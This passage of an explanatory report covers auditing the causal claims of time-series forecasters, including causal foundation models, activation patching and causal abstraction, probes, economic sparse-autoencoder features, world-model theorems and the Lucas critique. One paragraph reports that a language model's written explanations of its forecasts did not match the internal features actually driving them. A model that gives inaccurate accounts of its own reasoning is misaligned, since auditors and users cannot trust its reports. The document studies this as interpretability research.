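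The design is also open to doubt because each date supplies only one observation of each series, which is far too little to determine a new graph. The estimated graph would depend heavily on how similar the model requires neighbouring dates to be, and Thumm doesn't say under what conditions the data would determine the graph.

### Learning from simulated interventions

A causal foundation model does not use an explicit causal graph. It trains on simulated systems, including simulated interventions, and learns to predict the effects of an intervention from data recorded without it. These models train on a wide variety of simulated systems, whereas Bai's retraining of Chronos-2 used a single family.

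*Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) presents CausalTimePrior, a simulator that generates such training data. It randomly draws a causal graph of 3 to 10 series and the equations that link them, then runs the system with and without an intervention. In an early test, a small neural network trained on 100,000 of these systems had errors comparable to those of VARs fitted separately to each new system.

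The trained model inherits the simulator's assumptions. CausalTimePrior adds random noise to each equation, independently at each time step. Thumm and Chen note that representing hidden confounders that persist over time would require noise that depends on its past values. A week-long heatwave is one such confounder. Thumm and Chen have not checked the simulated systems against real causal series.

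*DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026), a benchmark on which Bai also tested forecasters, extends this work. It compares two identical networks, one trained on interventions and the other only on observations. The table shows how often each method gets the direction right. The benchmark's first collection covers eight causal structures, including some with confounders and instruments. In the second, the system switches between different sets of rules, and only the third has strict counterfactuals.

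| Method | Eight causal structures | Switching systems | Strict counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on interventions | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Same network trained on observations | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Regression that adjusts for confounders | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| VAR | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the series before the intervention | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training on interventions clearly helps in the first column. But the past mean scores slightly higher and does not use the intervention, so a score of 0.66 is poor evidence that a method has learned the effects of interventions. Comparing the two identical networks is more informative. When the test systems match the training systems, the advantage from training on interventions averages 0.09 and appears in all three training runs. It vanishes on the switching systems and the strict counterfactuals, whose dynamics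 were not in the training data, and every method scores near chance there.

Giving an ordinary forecasting model the intervention as an input doesn't have the same benefit. In a smaller sample, Chronos-2 predicted the direction correctly in 62 percent of cases when it received the planned treatment as a future covariate, and in 63 percent without it.

Thumm and colleagues also tried the approach on the wind tunnel that Bai used. After a change in the intake fan, a model trained only on simulations predicted the fan's speed with about half the error of a forecast that repeats the last value. But the model predicted nearly the same speed every time, and across trials its predictions were unrelated to the actual speeds. DoTime's simulator also leaves out confounders with a trend or a season, such as summer heat, which gives the planner another reason for caution.

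### One wrong arrow, two wrong verdicts

Suppose the planner tries causal discovery anyway, using the price $X$, the hours of air-conditioner use $M$ and consumption $Y$. In this new market, price affects consumption partly through air conditioning:

$$M = -0.8X + m, \qquad Y = -0.1X + 0.5M + e$$

The price $X$ and the two other influences are independent and normally distributed, and $X$ has variance 1. The total effect of price is $-0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) = -0.5$. Each of the three series is linked to the other two on the same day, and holding any one fixed does not make the other two independent. Causal discovery can therefore find the links but not the direction of any link.

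There are six ways to order three series from cause to effect, and all six fit the data equally well. They lead to only three reference effects:

- If price comes before consumption and air conditioning does not come before price, a regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone gives the effect, −0.5.
- If air conditioning comes first, then price, then consumption, air conditioning is a confounder. Holding it fixed gives −0.1.
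- If consumption comes before price, price has no effect on consumption, and the reference is 0.

With a tolerance of 0.2, as in the earlier audit, the verdicts are as follows.

| Forecaster's answer | Reference −0.5 (true) | Reference −0.1 | Reference 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| −0.3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| +0.3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If a planner mistakes air conditioning for a confounder, her audit will reject the forecaster that is exactly right and accept the one that ignores price. As with the earlier slope of 0, she wouldn't discover the mistake by using a longer record.

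Running the audit on all the plausible graphs is safer than running it on one. Yi and colleagues recommend checking how the graph changes across methods, settings and ways of preparing the data, and having experts validate it. The planner can also run the audit with each set of arrows that the data leave open. The forecaster that answers +0.3 fails under all of them, so she can reject it without knowing which graph is right.

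For the other forecasters, she can use the disagreement to decide what to find out next. If an auction sets the price the day before, consumption on the day cannot cause it, which rules out the last column. The forecaster that answers −0.3 then passes under both remaining references. To decide between −0.5 and 0, she needs to know whether customers adjust their air conditioners in response to the price or air-conditioner use affects the price. A survey of customers or a small trial might settle that, and would cost much less than establishing the whole graph.

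This only works if the list includes a graph that is close enough to the truth. All six orderings assume no hidden common cause, and an auction doesn't rule one out, since bidders and customers may both react to the same weather forecast. In the original electricity market, price and consumption are uncorrelated. If the weather is unrecorded, every faithful graph without a hidden common cause gives a reference of 0, so the graphs all agree, and the forecaster with slope 0 passes while the one with the true effect of −0.5 fails. The planner can avoid that mistake by adding a graph with hidden weather, but the list then no longer gives her a single reference to score against.

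## Can a causal graph be read from inside the forecaster?

The planner can't tell from her records which causal graph of the market is right, but her forecaster was trained on far more time series than she will ever have. If it learned a causal model of such markets during training, she could perhaps read the graph from its internal calculations.

She would then be dealing with two graphs. The first is the forecaster's own computation. The program calculates each intermediate result, called an activation, from earlier ones by a formula, so anyone with the model's files has an exact causal graph of the computation, down to single multiplications. She can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the program. But this graph is enormous, and none of its nodes has a label such as "demand" or "weather". The second graph is a short interpretation of the computation in terms of meaningful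 variables, and it can be wrong. For example, it might have arrows from weather and price to forecast consumption.

Even a correct interpretation of a forecaster describes only the forecaster. For the slope-0 forecaster from the first electricity market, the correct short graph has no arrow from price to consumption, although the market has one. The planner needs evidence that the interpretation is right, and further evidence that the market works the same way, to use a forecaster's internal graph as a guide to the market.

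### Swapping activations between runs

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a short causal graph describes how the network works. They run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, finish the calculation, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a forecaster receives the price $X$ and the weather $u$ and computes

$$h_1 = X + u, \qquad h_2 = X - u, \qquad \text{forecast} = 0.25h_1 - 0.75h_2.$$

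The network's forecast equals $-0.5X + u$, the best forecast in the first electricity market. The proposed interpretation is that the network represents the price $X$ and the weather $u$ separately and subtracts half the price from the weather. On Monday the price is 2 and the weather is 1, so the forecast is 0. On Tuesday the price is 0 and the weather is 2, so the forecast is 2. If the interpretation is right, putting Tuesday's price into Monday's run should give a forecast of 1.

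| Copied from Tuesday's run into Monday's | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −0.25 |
| $h_2$ | 2.25 |
| The average of $h_1$ and $h_2$, with half their difference unchanged | 1 |

Swapping either activation alone fails because each mixes price and weather. The average of the two is the price and half their difference is the weather, so swapping the average gives the predicted result. A rule for recombining activations like this is called an alignment map. In practice nobody knows the right map in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns one by adjusting it until swaps produce the outputs the short graph predicts.

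The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its central condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ the short graph and $i$ an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the short graph, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the graph's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the short graph under it. In one example, a circuit with seven variables is a correct abstraction of a network with thirteen. Each middle variable of the circuit corresponds to a pair of neurons, and one layer of the network has no counterpart in the circuit.

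Researchers usually report how often the two sides agree on the output across many swaps. Many different graphs can score 100 percent, so a perfect score is weaker evidence for the short graph than it appears.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

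Eighty-five parts of the network compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each has on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. A search in the other direction started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations gave the right output every time. It found 159, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

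Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

The planner faced a similar ambiguity, since three different markets fitted her records equally well, but an experiment on the price would have distinguished them. Méloux and colleagues could run any experiment they liked on their network, and the ambiguity remained. This is probably because the planner's variables, price and consumption, come with the records, whereas someone interpreting a network also chooses which groups of activations count as variables and how to read their values.

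XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A forecaster receives much more varied inputs, but it also has far more activations from which an explanation could be built. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest networks.

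They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it can be useful if it predicts how a network will behave. That standard is reasonable for a planner who only wants to know how her forecaster will respond to a new price path, but too low if she wants to use the graph as evidence about her customers.

### Any network, any algorithm

An alignment map can also do so much of the work that the network hardly matters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. They assume that:

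- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof works because a layer that distinguishes all inputs holds enough information to calculate anything that can be calculated from them. A sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, calculate any intermediate value the algorithm uses, and convert the result back into a state that produces the required output.

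Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks can't perform the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, and the task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two named people gives something to the other. With a flexible map, they matched a simple algorithm for this task to models with random, untrained parameters, and the swaps gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time. An untrained model doesn't contain this algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

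One reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues restricted the map to linear combinations of activations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model's performance did. This is encouraging, but the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so.

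Another reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues likewise connect which maps to allow with generalization and prediction. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Ordinary held-out data are not enough, because the flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names. A demanding test for the planner would be to fit the map on winter weeks with small price changes and check its predictions for summer weeks with large ones.

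### A copy of the price that nothing uses

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English language model with one added neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still combine it with the part of the model that determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". Swapping the combined quantity then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

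The same trick works on a price. Suppose a forecaster ignores the price and predicts from past consumption alone. One activation, $h_1$, holds the forecast. Another, $h_2$, holds a copy of the price that no later step uses. Now define

$$r = h_1 + 0.5h_2, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \text{forecast} = r - 0.5h_2.$$

On a day when the price is 2 and the forecast is 3, changing $h_2$ alone leaves the forecast at 3. Somebody could still call $r$ "underlying demand" and conclude that the forecaster subtracts half the price from it. On that day, $r$ is 4. If we copy in a price of 0 from another day and keep $r$ at 4, the forecast rises to 4, as we would expect under that interpretation. But it rises only because keeping $r$ fixed while changing $h_2$ forces $h_1$ to change.

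The test provides no evidence about the size of the price effect, even though the value it tested, −0.5, is the true effect in the planner's market. Defining $r$ as $h_1 + 0.7h_2$ would give an equally perfect score for an effect of −0.7.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, patching a component tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Removing $h_2$ here would change nothing, which would show that the interpretation is false. The result is rarely this clear in trained networks, because a direction that merely records a feature may also have some influence of its own. *Parasite Features* reports such false features in trained language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

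*Position* (2026) proposes stating the identifying assumptions behind causal claims about networks, a remedy econometricians would recognize. For patching, these include the assumptions that the chosen components account for every causal path and that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant path. The second resembles the requirement that an instrument affect the outcome only through the price. The paper's example is a well-known study of the language model GPT-2 that patched ten components without stating that they covered every path. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, so failing a causal abstraction test can still rule an interpretation out.

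### What can be read from Chronos-2

The most direct evidence about forecasters comes from probes. A probe is a simple model, here linear, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Bai fitted probes to Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 using 600 simulated histories of temperature, promotions and sales. Half were confounded and half randomized, and the true effect of promotion varied between −1.5 and 1.5. The scores below are for histories the probes had not seen. $R^2$ is the share of variation a probe explains.

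| Quantity read from the activations | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | Chronos-2 after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded or randomized history | 96% correct | 94% correct | 99% correct |
| True effect, randomized histories | $R^2$ = 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True effect, confounded histories | $R^2$ = 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Size of the confounding bias | $R^2$ ≈ 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Bai concludes that the forecasters represent the true effect but still answer with the association, as in the behavioural tests described earlier. Since the information is already there, retraining would mainly have to change how the forecaster uses it. The last column shows that retraining also changes the activations, not just the final step that turns them into a forecast.

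The probes support a weaker conclusion. A probe could recover the price perfectly from an unused copy, like $h_2$ above. Similarly, the forecasters' activations could preserve enough of the history for a probe to work out the effect, even if the forecaster never did. Bai gives good reason to think this is happening. Ordinary least-squares statistics calculated from the same histories distinguish the two kinds 99.8 percent of the time and explain 99.7 percent of the variation in the effect on randomized histories. Bai therefore describes the network as preserving the information rather than computing the estimate.

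Bai's probes only read the activations, so they don't show whether Chronos-2 uses the information they find. Showing that it does would require changing that information. For example, one could run the model on a history with an effect of 1, replace the part of the activations that encodes the effect with its counterpart from a history with an effect of 0, and check whether the model's response shrinks. One would also have to rule out the kind of false link just described.

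Training a probe requires correct answers, and the planner doesn't know the true effect in any real market. She could train it on simulated markets, but its readings would depend on how closely the simulations resembled her own market. If she has the variables needed to identify the effect, she can run a regression instead, which was more accurate than the probe in Bai's test.

If nobody records the weather, even a perfect probe can't identify the effect of price. The forecaster computes its activations from its inputs, so markets that produce the same records also produce the same activations, even if the effect of price differs between them.

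### A brain scan of an economic forecast

Language models that forecast from news are better suited to this kind of work because their activations are easier to connect with words such as "inflation". In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. This is an additional network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 131,072 features, they selected 7,278 related to economics and sorted them into 46 topics, such as monetary policy and leverage.

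The model read news articles and forecast 14 economic variables. Chen and colleagues then estimated each topic's contribution using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each feature would change the output. Forecasts of the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds drew most on fixed-income features, while forecasts of business investment drew on features for investment and capital spending. The model's written explanations of its forecasts did not match these contributions, so an auditor shouldn't rely on asking the model for its reasons.

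The researchers also changed features directly. This tests whether the model uses them, which probes don't do. For 13 of the 14 variables, the model's forecasts agreed with human survey expectations about as well as in an earlier study. The exception was the interest rate on three-month US government debt. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted a rise while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Its explanation cited investors moving into safe assets, which would normally lower that rate, and left out the central bank's rate cuts. When the researchers strengthened a feature for quantitative easing (large-scale asset purchases by a central bank), the model predicted a fall and its explanation included the central bank's response.

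So the feature can influence the forecast, but this doesn't show that its weakness caused the original mistake, because another feature that pushes interest-rate forecasts down might have worked as well. The researchers also knew which answer they wanted. A stricter test would strengthen the same feature by the same amount in other periods, including some when rates rose, and check whether the forecasts improved overall.

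They also compared strengthening a risk-aversion feature with giving the model written instructions. They offered the model two projects with the same risk but different values, so even a very cautious investor should choose the more valuable one. Strengthening the feature never changed the model's choice. Instructing the model to be more and more risk-averse eventually made it choose the worse project, but this also weakened features for capital budgeting, so the researchers couldn't attribute the new choice to risk aversion alone.

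These results give a list of concepts that influence a forecast and a way to adjust them. A causal graph would also need to show which concepts affect which others, and neither the contributions nor the adjustments establish that.

### When good performance requires a causal model

There is a theoretical argument that some AI systems must contain a causal model, whether or not anyone can find it by inspecting them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on its surroundings. Someone then intervenes by changing any of the variables in those surroundings, or by choosing at random between several such changes. If the agent still makes the best decision after every possible intervention, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences the payoff, along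 with the probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, except for finely balanced cases.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an adviser decides whether to start a reserve generator. Starting it earns a payoff equal to consumption $Y$, measured as a deviation from its usual level, and leaving it off earns 0. With probability $p$ somebody sets consumption to 1, and otherwise somebody sets the price to 2. The adviser knows $p$ but not the result of the draw. If $\beta$ is the effect of price on consumption, the expected payoff from starting the generator is

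$$p + (1 - p) \times 2\beta.$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half if $\beta = -0.5$, and when $p$ is above one sixth if $\beta = -0.1$. An adviser who always switches at the right point therefore reveals $\beta$, and repeating the exercise with other interventions reveals the rest of the graph.

The result also holds approximately when the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones. The reconstructed probabilities are then slightly wrong, and some weak causal links may be missing.

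The theorem can apply to a forecaster, even one that isn't an agent in the everyday sense, because Richens and Everitt count prediction as a decision scored by accuracy. But the theorem requires good performance after interventions, which an ordinary forecaster lacks. For example, it doesn't apply to the slope-0 forecaster, whose forecasts get much worse once the planner sets the price.

Training a foundation model on thousands of series from different settings may not have the same effect as training it on many interventions. In most of those series, whatever determined the price in the past still determines it in the part the model has to predict, so the model can do well by learning each series' associations. Bai's retraining on randomized promotions comes closer to what the theorem requires, though it covers interventions on only one variable. Even varied training data may not identify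 the causal model, and Richens and Everitt point out that an agent then can't learn it, and so can't become robust in their sense.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changed environments with changed goals. Their agent takes actions to reach goals made up of several steps, in an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Suppose it can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

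$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}.$$

If the probability is 0.5 and the agent achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.11 with 51 steps and 0.03 with 501. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered these probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The proof requires the agent to observe the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this requirement.

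This theorem is less useful to the planner than the paper's title suggests. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even part of one from its choices. A forecaster that only predicts takes no actions towards a goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even an agent that meets the theorem's conditions need not know which of two simultaneous variables, such as price and consumption on the same day, causes the other. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not whether the agent uses that information to plan.

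Using the 2024 theorem in an audit would be circular. The planner could infer that her forecaster contains the right causal model if she knew that it stayed accurate after interventions on her market. But to know that, she would need the experiments or reference effects she hoped the forecaster's internal graph would replace. Richens and colleagues warn of a similar circularity in the patching tests, because expecting a system to respond consistently to interventions on its internal model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

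## How far beyond past experience can the audit reach?

Suppose the planner gets permission to change the electricity price by a random amount every month, and she finds that a one-unit increase lowers consumption in the same month by 0.5. Because the changes were random, no confounder can have distorted this reference effect. It can still be wrong for her next decision if that decision changes what customers expect.

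### When customers look ahead

Some customers plan ahead, for example by replacing an old heater before prices rise. Their consumption $y_t$ depends on this month's price $x_t$ and on the price $x^e_{t+1}$ they expect next month, all measured as deviations from usual levels:

$$y_t = -0.3x_t - 0.4x^e_{t+1}$$

During the experiment, half of any price change carried over to the next month. Customers came to expect $0.5x_t$, so the equation became $y_t = -0.3x_t - 0.2x_t = -0.5x_t$.

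Now the company introduces a tariff under which price changes are permanent. Customers who know this expect today's price to last, so a one-unit increase lowers consumption by 0.7. Under a tariff whose increases lasted only one month, it would lower consumption by 0.3. The customers and the coefficients −0.3 and −0.4 are the same in all three cases. A forecaster that answers −0.5 matches the experiment exactly but is wrong under both new tariffs.

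In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the equations of an economic model summarize people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, so a new policy rule changes the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Good short-term forecasts don't show that a model will hold under a new rule, because the old equations can work well until the rule changes.

One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. A 10 percent credit on a 100-dollar machine saves the company 10 dollars now, which is worth 11.40 dollars a year later if the cost of capital is 14 percent. If the credit is permanent, next year's buyers get it too, which lowers the value of a used machine. If the machine wears out by 15 percent a year, the remaining 85 percent is worth 8.50 dollars less than it would be without next year's credit, so the net gain is only 2.90 dollars.

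If the credit lasts a year and then disappears for five years on average, the company keeps the full 11.40 dollars. Buying in a year without the credit also becomes less attractive, because the credit has a one in five chance of returning the next year and lowering the machine's value by 8.50 dollars, an average loss of 1.70 dollars. The credit therefore raises the incentive to buy by 13.10 dollars, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. Standard estimates at the time assumed that companies expected every tax change to be permanent. Lucas expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce the ratio somewhat, but still thought the true stimulus could be several times the estimate.

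A permanent change has a larger effect than a temporary one in the planner's market but a smaller effect in the market for machines, so an auditor can't use one general rule to correct for expectations.

Sometimes the relation disappears altogether. Lucas describes sellers who mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own product and produce more. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent, and output is 0.5 percent higher for each extra point of inflation. If the government permanently raises inflation to 4 percent, it gets no extra output once sellers expect that rate, even though the 0.5 percent estimate was accurate for the past data.

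### The same prices, by surprise or by rule

Suppose a rise in fuel costs pushes the electricity price up by one unit. Under the old rule, the increase halves each month. The planner considers a new tariff that would keep the price one unit higher for two months and then return it to normal. She could produce the same prices without telling anyone, by unexpectedly adding 0.5 in the second month and subtracting 0.5 in the third.

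| | Price in months 1, 2 and 3 | Consumption in months 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One surprise under the old rule | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 |
| The tariff's prices, as a run of surprises | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| The tariff, known in advance | 1, 1, 0 | −0.7, −0.3, 0 |

With the tariff, customers cut back more in the first month because they expect the high price to last, and less in the second because they know it is about to end. A forecaster such as Chronos-2 receives the planned prices as a list of numbers, which doesn't show whether customers know them. The forecaster gives the same answer for both versions of the tariff's prices, so it must be wrong about at least one. A covariate that records announcements could help if the history contains enough of them.

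Christopher Sims's practical response to Lucas was to treat a change in the policy rule as a series of surprises. McKay and Wolf (2023) explain in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that a method Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995 adds a new policy shock in every period, each just large enough to make the alternative rule hold. The method needs only the measured effects of one type of shock and no full model of how people decide. But it estimates what happens when policy repeatedly surprises people, so its answer is wrong if they know the rule.

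Eric Leeper and Zha argued in 2003 that the difference may not matter if the required shocks are small enough, since people then have little reason to change their expectations. Suppose the planner holds the price one unit higher by surprise, using the same shocks as in the earlier example, of 1 at first and then 0.5 every month. If ordinary monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 1, no single shock looks unusual. After three months her shocks add up to 2, which is still unremarkable because the total of three ordinary shocks has a standard deviation of 1.7. After two years they add up to 12.5, about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, and attentive customers would suspect a new rule.

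Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, similarly concludes that surprises are most credible when they are brief and moderate in size, while large, persistent shocks in one direction may lead people to revise their beliefs. Wang estimates how an oil-supply shock would affect the US economy if the central bank held its interest rate fixed for 3, 12 or 24 months. By this standard, the three-month estimate is the most credible.

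A counterfactual that uses only small shocks can still be wrong if people hear about the policy in advance. The two-month tariff needs surprises of only 0.5, yet announcing it changes the first month's effect from −0.5 to −0.7. Leeper and Zha's argument is therefore more useful for an unannounced decision than for even a modest published tariff.

### Building a new rule out of old announcements

McKay and Wolf show how to work out the effect of a new rule from records made entirely under the old one. They assume that people care about the path they expect a policy to take, not whether a rule or a one-time decision produces it. An analyst can then imitate the new rule by combining announcements whose effects are already known.

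Suppose the planner's company has sometimes announced price changes one or two months ahead, and she has measured how consumption responds. After an announced one-unit increase takes effect, it halves each month, as under the old rule. To imitate the tariff, she starts from the fuel-cost shock and adds two announcements, both made in the first month.

| | Price in months 1, 2 and 3 | Consumption in months 1, 2 and 3 |
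|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cost shock under the old rule | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 |
| Announced increase of 0.5 for month 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.2, −0.25, −0.125 |
| Announced cut of 0.5 for month 3 | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.25 |
| Total | 1, 1, 0 | −0.7, −0.3, 0 |

The total is exactly the effect of the tariff. The planner never used the numbers −0.3 and −0.4, and she didn't need to know how her company set prices in the past.

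In general, let $x$ and $y$ be the paths of price and consumption after the fuel-cost shock under the old rule. The columns of the matrices $\Theta_x$ and $\Theta_y$ hold the measured responses of price and consumption to each policy shock. The analyst chooses a list of shock sizes $\nu$ so that the price path $x + \Theta_x\nu$ obeys the new rule. If the rule depends on consumption, the condition includes that path too. Consumption under the new rule is then

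$$y + \Theta_y\nu.$$

McKay and Wolf prove that this works for a broad class of models, including many that economists use to study business cycles. It depends on the following assumptions:

- Apart from the policy rule, the economy is linear, so that doubling an announcement doubles its effect.
- Policy affects people only through its current and expected path. This fails if customers read a price rise as a sign that the company knows about a coming shortage, because a new rule would change what a price rise tells them.
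- The old and new rules each lead to a single outcome.

The linear approximation suits policy rules for responding to economic fluctuations but is less suited to policies that change the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target.

To reproduce any possible path over 24 months, the planner would need 24 separately measured shocks, each with a differently shaped price path. When fewer are available, McKay and Wolf choose the combination that minimizes the sum of squared deviations from the new rule.

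If the planner has never announced a price change two months ahead, the closest she can get to her target price path of 1, 1, 0 and 0 over four months is 1, 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19. The estimated effect on consumption in the first three months is then −0.6, −0.38 and −0.19, while the true effect is −0.7, −0.3 and 0. She can see the problem because the price path misses its target.

In practice, a few measured shocks can be enough to approximate a range of policies. McKay and Wolf take two measured US monetary policy shocks, one that moves interest rates briefly and another that moves them more gradually. They ask how the economy would respond to a shock that depresses investment under five alternative policies. The two shocks can approximate four of the policies quite accurately, including one that stabilizes total spending, but not a fixed interest rate. Even when the approximation is close,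 whether the effects are right still depends on the assumptions and on the estimates of the two shocks.

The method can give an audit a reference effect for a rule that nobody has tried. But few companies have a long record of announcements that customers believed and that were made for reasons unrelated to demand. A planner without such a record can still use the experiment to audit responses to price surprises, as long as she doesn't present the result as an assessment of a new tariff.

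### How unusual is the scenario?

A linear VAR produces an answer for any scenario, however extreme. If a price rise of 1 lowers consumption by 0.5 in the model, a rise of 100 lowers it by 50. The output doesn't show that the records contain no such price.

Antolín-Díaz and colleagues propose a plausibility metric to provide that warning. It measures how far a conditional forecast is from the forecast without conditions. In a structural VAR, every scenario implies a distribution for future shocks, which normally have mean 0 and variance 1. The more a scenario changes that distribution, the less plausible it is.

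A simplified version of the score squares the average size of each shock and adds up the results. In the original electricity market, the price was the sum of the weather $u$ and the fuel cost $v$. Suppose a scenario puts the price 2 above forecast. The most likely cause is a weather shock of 1 and a fuel-cost shock of 1, for a score of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. If the planner attributes the whole rise to fuel, the score is $2^2 = 4$, which means the same price path is less plausible with only that cause. The initial supply shock of six standard deviations in the earlier Strait of Hormuz scenario would add 36 to the score.

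The metric helps an auditor rank scenarios, but someone still has to decide how far from past experience is too far. It also can't detect a new rule. The announced two-month tariff would get the same score as the run of surprises with the same prices, although customers respond differently to the two.

An auditor could make a similar rough check on a foundation model by having it forecast the price series itself and seeing where the planned prices fall within the predicted quantiles. She should check the whole path as well as individual dates, because a price at the top of its usual range is unremarkable for one day but very unusual for sixty days in a row.

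### The right history with the wrong weights

A forecaster can fail outside past experience even when the rules that generate the series stay the same and there is no hidden confounder. *Causal Forecasting* (Vankadara, Faller and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens in a series that changes slowly. Today's value is close to both yesterday's and the value from the day before, so a forecaster can predict well from either one, regardless of which affects today's value.

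Suppose the true process is

$$x_t = 0.99x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ has variance 1 and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 0.02. A forecaster wrongly predicts $0.99x_{t-2}$. On past data, its error variance is only 0.04. Now somebody sets yesterday's value at random, over its usual range. Today's value follows the new one, but the forecaster still relies on the day before, and its error variance jumps to 1.98. Always predicting the average would give an error variance of 1.

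Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the errors in the forecaster's weights on the two past values, and $\rho$ the correlation between those values. The forecaster's error variance is the noise variance plus

$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2\rho d_1d_2 \quad \text{on past data}, \qquad d_1^2 + d_2^2 \quad \text{after the intervention}.$$

In the example, $d_1$ and $d_2$ have opposite signs, so the correlation hides most of the error until the intervention removes the correlation. Vankadara and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two error variances can differ in a VAR. The limit loosens as the past values become more strongly correlated. For a one-step forecast, it equals the forecaster's avoidable error on past data multiplied by $2\kappa - 1$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the past values' covariance matrix. With two past values of equal variance and correlation $\rho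 \geq 0$, $\kappa = (1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. The multiplier is then 5 when the correlation is 0.5 and 397 when it is 0.99.

Unlike confounding, this problem shrinks with more data, because the correct weights also give the best forecasts. But when a series moves slowly, finding those weights takes a very long record. Similarly, if consumption depends on yesterday's price and prices barely change from day to day, a forecaster can assign the effect to the wrong day without losing much accuracy, though a one-day price pulse would expose the mistake.

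Comparing forecasters can also expose a problem when there is no reference effect. Vankadara and colleagues trained two neural networks on traffic data and then altered part of the input. The networks disagreed more about the altered series than about the original. At most one can be right, so the disagreement is evidence of an error, although agreement would not have shown that both were correct.

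### Old values and new ones

WhatIf-Bench tests how well forecasters handle input values they haven't seen. Its histories contain events, which are periods when somebody moves one or more inputs away from their usual settings and the outcome responds. The forecaster predicts the outcome of one more event, which either repeats the input values of an earlier event or goes beyond them. Ashok and colleagues built 37,665 of these tasks from the four kinds of simulated system mentioned earlier.

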